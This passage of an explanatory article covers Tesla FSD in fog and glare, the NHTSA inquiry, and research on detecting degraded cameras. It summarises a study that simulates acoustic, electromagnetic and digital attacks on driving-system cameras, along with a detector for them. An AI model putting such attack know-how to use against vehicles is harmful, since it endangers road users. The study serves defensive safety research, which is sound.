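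Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. The company has also posted that the system can drive in whiteout conditions, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying the system "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA quotes both statements and asks Tesla whether they match what the system has demonstrated. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If that is right, the monitor is needed less in low sun, but the claim doesn't cover fog or dust.

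Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 5 August the company asked for more time for some of them, and NHTSA agreed the next day, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In October 2026 Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the inquiry as still in progress and listed no resulting recall in its timeline.

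### A missing alarm with an unknown cause

Neither NHTSA nor Tesla has published internal confidence scores from the nine crashes. The public record therefore shows that an alarm was missing or late, but not why, and at least three explanations fit the record.

The monitor's score for "degraded" may have risen but stayed below the threshold. That would be a low-confidence error, and lowering the threshold would help. Alternatively, the monitor may have been confident that the view was clear, perhaps because its training data contained few examples of dust or glare. In that case, lowering the threshold would achieve little, and Tesla would have to retrain the monitor. The monitor may also have detected the problem but waited for several seconds of bad frames before alerting the driver, much as Uber's software in Tempe delayed braking for one second. The thresholds, error counts and time intervals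 that the agency has requested would help to distinguish these possibilities.

An alert also works only if the driver notices it. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is paying attention, but Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this check doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Many drivers wear sunglasses in low sun, so the check may be off when glare makes their attention most necessary.

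### A changed explanation as an alarm

Some newer driving models output a written reason along with the path they plan to take. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a change in that reason could reveal a degraded camera. They used Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that plans 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds.

1. Run the model on one of 1,996 recorded driving scenes and store its path and explanation.
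2. Add noise, artificial fog, darkness or excess brightness to all the camera images, and run the model again with the same random seed.
3. Raise an alarm if even one word of the explanation has changed.
4. Count the event as unsafe if the two paths differ by more than 5 metres.

The table gives results for five of the eight disturbances. The false alarm rate is a share of the scenes that did not count as unsafe.

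| Disturbance | Unsafe events | Unsafe events caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Darkness | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Dense fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Severe noise | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

The alarm performs best in the conditions with the fewest unsafe scenes. In dense fog, about 944 of the 1,996 scenes were unsafe by this definition, and the alarm missed about 378 of them. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that when the image signal is weak, the language part of the model defaults to phrases common in its training text, so the explanation stays the same while the path changes.

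In one failure, the model first generated an explanation that it was keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. With severe noise, the explanation was that it was keeping its lane because nothing needed attention. The vehicle was missing from the second explanation, which is the kind of loss that NHTSA described in the Teslas. The second explanation is as fluent and firm as the first, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj found no sign of doubt in the wording when the images were bad. A threshold on the model's expressed certainty would therefore accept both explanations, whereas comparing them reveals the missing vehicle.

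"Unsafe" is too strong a word for these events. The paper measures a change in path as the square root of the summed squared gaps over all 64 positions, so a 5-metre change means a typical gap of about 0.6 metres per position. A changed path also isn't always a worse one. Severe noise changed the path by more than 5 metres in 70.6% of scenes, but the average distance from the path the recorded car took rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres.

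The first step is the bigger obstacle, because a car in fog has no clean version of the same image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say they haven't built a monitor for use on the road. They propose comparing explanations from one frame to the next and treating a sudden change as a warning if the scene hasn't changed. But the car would have to judge whether the scene had changed from the same foggy images. If the vehicle ahead drops out of the explanation, it may have turned off the road or the camera may have lost it.

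False alarms would also make up a larger share of all alarms on the road than in the test. With mild noise, 82% of the alarms were correct, largely because nearly a fifth of the scenes were unsafe. If only one frame in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. The model is also far too slow at present. It took 8 to 15 seconds to process each frame on a data-centre processor, and a car at 100 km/h travels 220 to 420 metres in that time.

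### Detecting interference with the cameras

Attackers can also degrade a camera's images. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulates three such attacks. In the first, sound waves disturb the image stabiliser's motion sensors and blur the picture. In the second, electromagnetic interference puts coloured strips across it. The third makes small changes to the digital image that fill it with ghost objects. The attacker cannot query the driving software and doesn't aim for any particular mistake.

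They tried these on two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for every collision or traffic offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. The table gives the scores under the blur attack.

| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
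| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

These scores come from a single route of 1,130 metres and vary a lot. Interfuser scored 100 under some of the interference attacks, more than it did without an attack, because it drove so cautiously on the undisturbed run that it ran out of time. The drop in score when every frame is blurred is much too large to be explained by a quirk of the route.

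Sahu and colleagues built a detector, also called AD², against these attacks. It takes images from three cameras with overlapping views, at two moments a twentieth of a second apart, and checks whether they are consistent. An object in the area where the left and centre cameras' views overlap should appear in both images, and the scene should barely change between the two moments. The detector then assigns one of four labels: normal, blur, ghost objects or electromagnetic interference. A confidence threshold on single detections makes no such comparison, so a ghost object with a score of 0.95 would pass it.

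On 4,450 test samples from a different route, the detector made no mistakes. It is small and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample. But even with no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17%, or two false alarms a minute at 20 frames per second.

The detector had also seen all three attacks in training. When Sahu and colleagues tried a method that learns only what normal images look like, it partly separated blurred images from normal ones but could not separate images from the other two attacks. The detector would have to assign a new kind of interference to one of its four labels, just as the sign classifier must assign a horse trailer to one of its three. Fog might well be labeled normal, since it affects all the cameras alike and hardly changes in a twentieth of a second, but the study didn't test it.

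Sahu and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Many earlier detectors looked strong under this assumption until adaptive attacks defeated them. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise patterns of sound or electromagnetic waves, which background noise would disturb. This is a fair point about the two physical attacks, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which the attacker adds to the digital image. They also leave the car's response to an alarm to future work, though they suggest switching to a simple backup controller that parks the car.

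### Checking the cameras against radar and lidar

All the monitors described so far check the camera's images or the driving model's processing of them. Radar gives the car evidence that doesn't depend on the camera. It measures distance and relative speed with radio waves. Glare doesn't affect these waves, and fog and dust barely weaken them. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness, but dense fog scatters that light.

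A second sensor can find a vehicle that the camera missed. If the camera misses a vehicle ahead 20% of the time in glare, the radar misses it 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, both miss it only 2% of the time. The planner can then brake for a vehicle that has no camera box, which no camera threshold could achieve.

Disagreement between the sensors can also serve as a monitor. In an invented example, the camera normally fails to confirm 5% of the objects that the radar reports, including false radar echoes, and 40% of them in fog. If it fails to confirm three of the next five, that is about 200 times as likely in fog as in clear air. Real failures come in clusters, which makes the evidence weaker than this. The disagreement indicates that the camera is probably degraded even if the system was never trained to recognize fog, so the method also covers mud on the lens or a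 kind of dust missing from the training data. It needs objects for the sensors to disagree about, so on an empty road it would not detect fog until the first vehicle appeared.

In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Musk justified doing without radar by writing that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Radar does produce false echoes, for example from bridges and metal signs, and software that relies on them will brake unnecessarily. If the camera is right nearly all the time, adding a noisier sensor can make the average decision worse. But that average mostly reflects driving in clear weather, while the reason to have radar is the small share of driving in which the camera fails.

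The agency has asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document is not public. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the document's title proves nothing, since it could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical case.

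Extra sensors are not enough either. The simulated attacks on Transfuser and Interfuser disturbed only the cameras, but the cars crashed even though their other sensors worked normally. Each system feeds its sensor data into one network that was trained with working cameras, so it may never have learned to rely on the other sensors when the images are bad. Interfuser's performance fell less than Transfuser's under most of the attacks, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a separate safety controller that limits the network's actions. The car in Tempe also had radar and lidar, but its software discarded the data they had collected on the pedestrian's movement.

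Cross-checking therefore requires a rule for disagreement that doesn't depend on the sensor in doubt. One such rule would be to brake gently when the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't. Tesla could not add this rule to its newer cars through software alone, because they have no radar. Jalopnik expects that any remedy for those cars would be another update to help FSD detect when its cameras are blinded and warn the driver in time.
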